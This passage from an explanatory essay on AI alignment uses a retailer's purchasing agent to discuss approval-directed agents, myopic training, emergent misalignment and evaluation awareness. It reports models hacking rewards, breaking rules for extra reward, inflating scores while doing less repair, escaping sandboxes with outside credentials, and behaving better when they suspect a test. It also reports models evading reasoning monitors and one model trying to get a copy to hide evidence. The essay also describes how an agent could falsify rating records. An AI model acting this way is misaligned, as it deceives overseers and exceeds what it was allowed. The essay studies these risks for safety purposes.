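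Christiano's remedy is to choose the agent's internal steps by approval too. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would rate that calculation highly. Suppose the retailer's agent could search for wordings that make buyers overlook a director's history. An agent that maximizes the buyer's approval has a reason to run the search, because it leads to higher ratings. An internally approval-directed agent would run it only if the buyer would approve of the search itself, and no sensible buyer would. Christiano says that such an agent wouldn't try to exploit Hugh's mistakes, because the resulting approval would not come about "for approved reasons".

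An agent can't choose every internal step by asking whether Hugh would approve. Working out whether he would approve of moving a number from one part of memory to another itself requires moving numbers around, so the program must specify the lowest-level steps directly. Christiano replies that the same is true of goal-directed programs, since their programmers also choose the low-level instructions and rules of thumb, and the goal shows up only in the behavior of the whole program.

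Data is a bigger obstacle, because there are far fewer examples of a user approving of a mental step than of one thing leading to another. Christiano thought this was manageable. He gave the example of a crude rule he had written, while programming, to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimization. He could instead have labeled some examples and trained a model to predict his choice.

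He called whether anyone can build an intelligent agent without internal goals probably the most important question to follow up, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. He said it would be difficult if developers searched through possible agents as black boxes and kept the ones that behaved well, with no control over how those agents worked inside. The agents they kept might maximize reported approval in the tests and do something else afterwards, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction and produced people who use contraception.

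Christiano considered such a search unlikely. Training a large neural network is somewhat different, because gradient descent uses the network's internal structure, but developers still have only a limited understanding of the result. The closest current equivalent to internal approval would be rating the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. This is useful only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is really doing. In their work on models that reason about how they will be graded, OpenAI researchers warn that this reasoning may not stay readable as training continues.

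### What myopic training leaves open

Myopic methods such as MONA also change how training assigns credit, without anyone approving what goes on inside the agent. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo argues that this doesn't determine what the agent learns. If the overseer rates actions by their long-term effects, the agent has to think about those effects to earn good ratings, and it may come to care about them. It would then pursue them beyond the next rating, although training never rewarded it for doing so.

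The MONA experiments suggest that myopic training is still useful, but the retailer can't tell from it which of the aims in the table the agent has learned.

Ngo has been more hopeful than Christiano on that question. In a GPT-3-era discussion, Ngo suggested that a model trained to follow instructions might learn to do just that. Early in training, the model knows little about its overseer and may not even have the concept of a reward, so "get a high rating" would be an odd thing for it to learn. Ngo also expected thousands of researchers to spend years studying what a powerful system does in the world, which is far more effort than people would put into any single training rating. An agent that cared only about quick ratings would have no particular reason to do well in that longer evaluation.

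Christiano answered that models were already responding to quirks in how people labeled their data, which suggests that they can build a simple picture of the overseer quite early. He also thought people couldn't easily find out which training methods generalize well, since an agent with the wrong aim could also look good for long periods. If people really tried to get a helpful generalization, he put the chance of success at no less than 25 or 50 percent when arguing with pessimists, and no more than 50 or 75 percent when arguing with optimists. He was most hopeful about short hops, in which a model stays helpful while becoming moderately smarter and then helps train the next one.

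### How reward hacking spreads

Experiments show that training a model on one narrow kind of misbehavior can produce many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also give dangerous medical advice.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in models that had learned to hack their rewards in a realistic training setup. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) says that the Anthropic team then gave these models ordinary safety training based on human feedback. The misbehavior disappeared from tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

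Anthropic also tried inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that the bad behavior is acceptable. The idea is that a model with permission to hack doesn't learn to be an assistant that breaks the rules. This cut the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic began using the method to train Claude.

Dubiński and colleagues suspected that such remedies partly hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80 percent were ordinary and 20 percent were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to a set of standard questions, but when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

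Training on a mixture of insecure code and harmless chat had a larger effect. With 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly well behaved on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time when its instructions asked for a code-like format. Training a model on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 harmless conversations left a rate of only 0.41 percent with the same instructions.

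Inoculation had a similar weakness. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Without that instruction, it behaved much better, but telling it to be direct and honest brought some of the misalignment back. This effect was weaker, but didn't always disappear, when models trained on their own outputs or on data that included reasoning.

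Dubiński and colleagues ran small experiments in which models copied examples, and did not test reinforcement learning. Still, the experiments show how an agent could pass every standard test and yet behave differently whenever a supplier's file resembles something from a bad batch of training data. A developer who doesn't know what was in the batch is unlikely to guess what to test for.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks with explicit rules, such as a limit on how often the agent could use an outside service. The agent could always finish the work within the rules, but breaking them earned more reward than any permitted strategy. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks had this conflict, the trained agent broke the rules for more reward in 97.9 percent of attempts on one task.

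In that task, the extra reward came from real extra work. In another, the agent was supposed to repair software and publish proof that it worked. Its reported score approached the maximum while it did less repair, so a retailer that watched only the scores would have approved of both agents.

Learned compliance can also carry over to new kinds of rules. Shen subtracted a fixed penalty whenever an automatic check found that the agent had broken a rule. In theory, this is enough to prevent violations if the penalty is larger than the extra reward the best rule-breaking strategy earns over the best permitted one. Agents trained with the penalty on resource limits were then tested on 32 new tasks with changing rules about evidence. They completed 89.1 percent of the tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1 percent for agents trained on reward alone, and both groups finished all the actual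 work. However, the check never missed a violation, and the retailer has no comparable check for forced labor.

### Models that recognize tests

We can test what an agent is aiming at by putting it in situations where the possible aims would lead to different actions. These tests are becoming less reliable because models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, said it suspected a test or refused to answer about 13 percent of the time, and it generally behaved unusually well afterward (Transformer, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*). When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content, the model misbehaved more in some cases. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognizing tests explained only part of its improvement.

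Counting what a model says about being tested can badly understate how often it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, reports that the model's internal activity clearly suggested awareness of a test in 6.8 percent of conversation turns, while the model also said so in only 0.3 percent of turns. The internal signs appeared in about 29 percent of whole transcripts. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on its behavior so far.

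This makes encouraging test results hard to interpret. According to Forkast, the testing firm Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the newer model might be less aware of tests, or might just show it less. METR (2026), another outside evaluator, also reviewed the model. OpenAI had reported incidents that included an attempt to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehavior. METR said it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

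The newest models fit that description. In November 2026, Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Better training may explain the whole improvement, but the results can't rule out that Mythos 5.2 has become better at recognizing tests.

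OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from the same month, showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes these findings from OpenAI's report and concludes that, unless something changes, testers should assume future versions always know when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already cautioned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

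A model that behaves better in tests isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic suspected that recognizing a test reminded Sonnet 4.5 of its ethical principles. OpenAI's researchers say that when a model reasons about its graders, it may be hard to tell whether it is pursuing a good grade for its own sake or as a means to another goal. In all these cases, the test measures how the agent behaves when it suspects it is being tested, and the retailer wants to know how it behaves the rest of the time.

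### Checking real purchases instead

Random reviews of real purchases avoid this problem. Nobody writes the heater file to tempt the agent, so it contains no implausible company names or conveniently placed passwords. The agent has also made its decision before the coin selects the file. It may still suspect that some real purchases are tests. If it suspects one in ten, it will behave better than usual in about a tenth of the reviewed purchases and a tenth of the others, so the reviewed purchases will still be representative.

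However, the reviewers have to look at the original decision. If the retailer reruns the agent on the selected file so that a buyer can watch it work, the agent may be able to tell that the rerun is a test. It may also recognize a test in the 1,000 fake supplier files that a retailer might use to look for rare disasters. A retailer could check for this by comparing how the agent treats disreputable directors in fake files and in real ones, if it can find enough real files with such directors.

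The guarantee would still fail if the agent could predict the draw or edit the stored files afterwards. These are security problems, and a retailer can greatly reduce them by keeping the draw and the files on systems the agent can't reach.

Rare triggers are harder to detect. Suppose one in 10,000 of the 10 million daily purchases contains a cue like the code format in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, and the agent misbehaves in 22 percent of those. That makes 220 bad purchases a day, and the 100 daily reviews would include one about every 15 months. This is still better than a standard test without the cue, which would never find any.

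Timing is the worst problem, because random reviews sample only the agent's current behavior. An agent that wants a high recorded score but can't yet change the records will make excellent purchases for a year. If it gets write access in November and alters the ratings skillfully, the database will still show excellent ratings afterwards. The buyers would need to see the change before it took effect, and the coin has only a 0.001 percent chance of selecting it for review.

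### Which overseers this affects most

The problem is mildest for an agent that should track the ratings its staff actually give. That target differs from "a high recorded score" mainly when someone falsifies a rating, and frequent ratings give training many chances to correct a bad prediction. This advantage is limited, because the agent can do exactly what its designers specified and still learn behavior that fools the staff.

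With a spot-checked overseer, corrections come more slowly, but the retailer does eventually see the careful buyer's actual verdicts on real purchases, which it needs to catch an agent that predicts those verdicts badly.

A reflective overseer makes the problem much worse, because all the real ratings come from shorter reflection. "Do what the buyer would say after four hours" fits those ratings at least as well as "do what the buyer would say after a century", and it is simpler. The retailer would be relying entirely on the agent to generalize from the shorter reflection to the century.

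Hypothetical overseers raise different problems for training. Approval in advance comes from a real person, so it gives training about as much evidence as ordinary ratings do, though Ngo's worry also applies. A counterfactual oracle has to ignore its own influence on the labels, but training can't distinguish an oracle that ignores this influence from one that has never had a chance to use it. The agent that Everitt and colleagues describe has no reason to edit its real reward function as long as it maximizes their formula. A retailer that trained an agent on that formula would still have to find out whether the agent had learned it.
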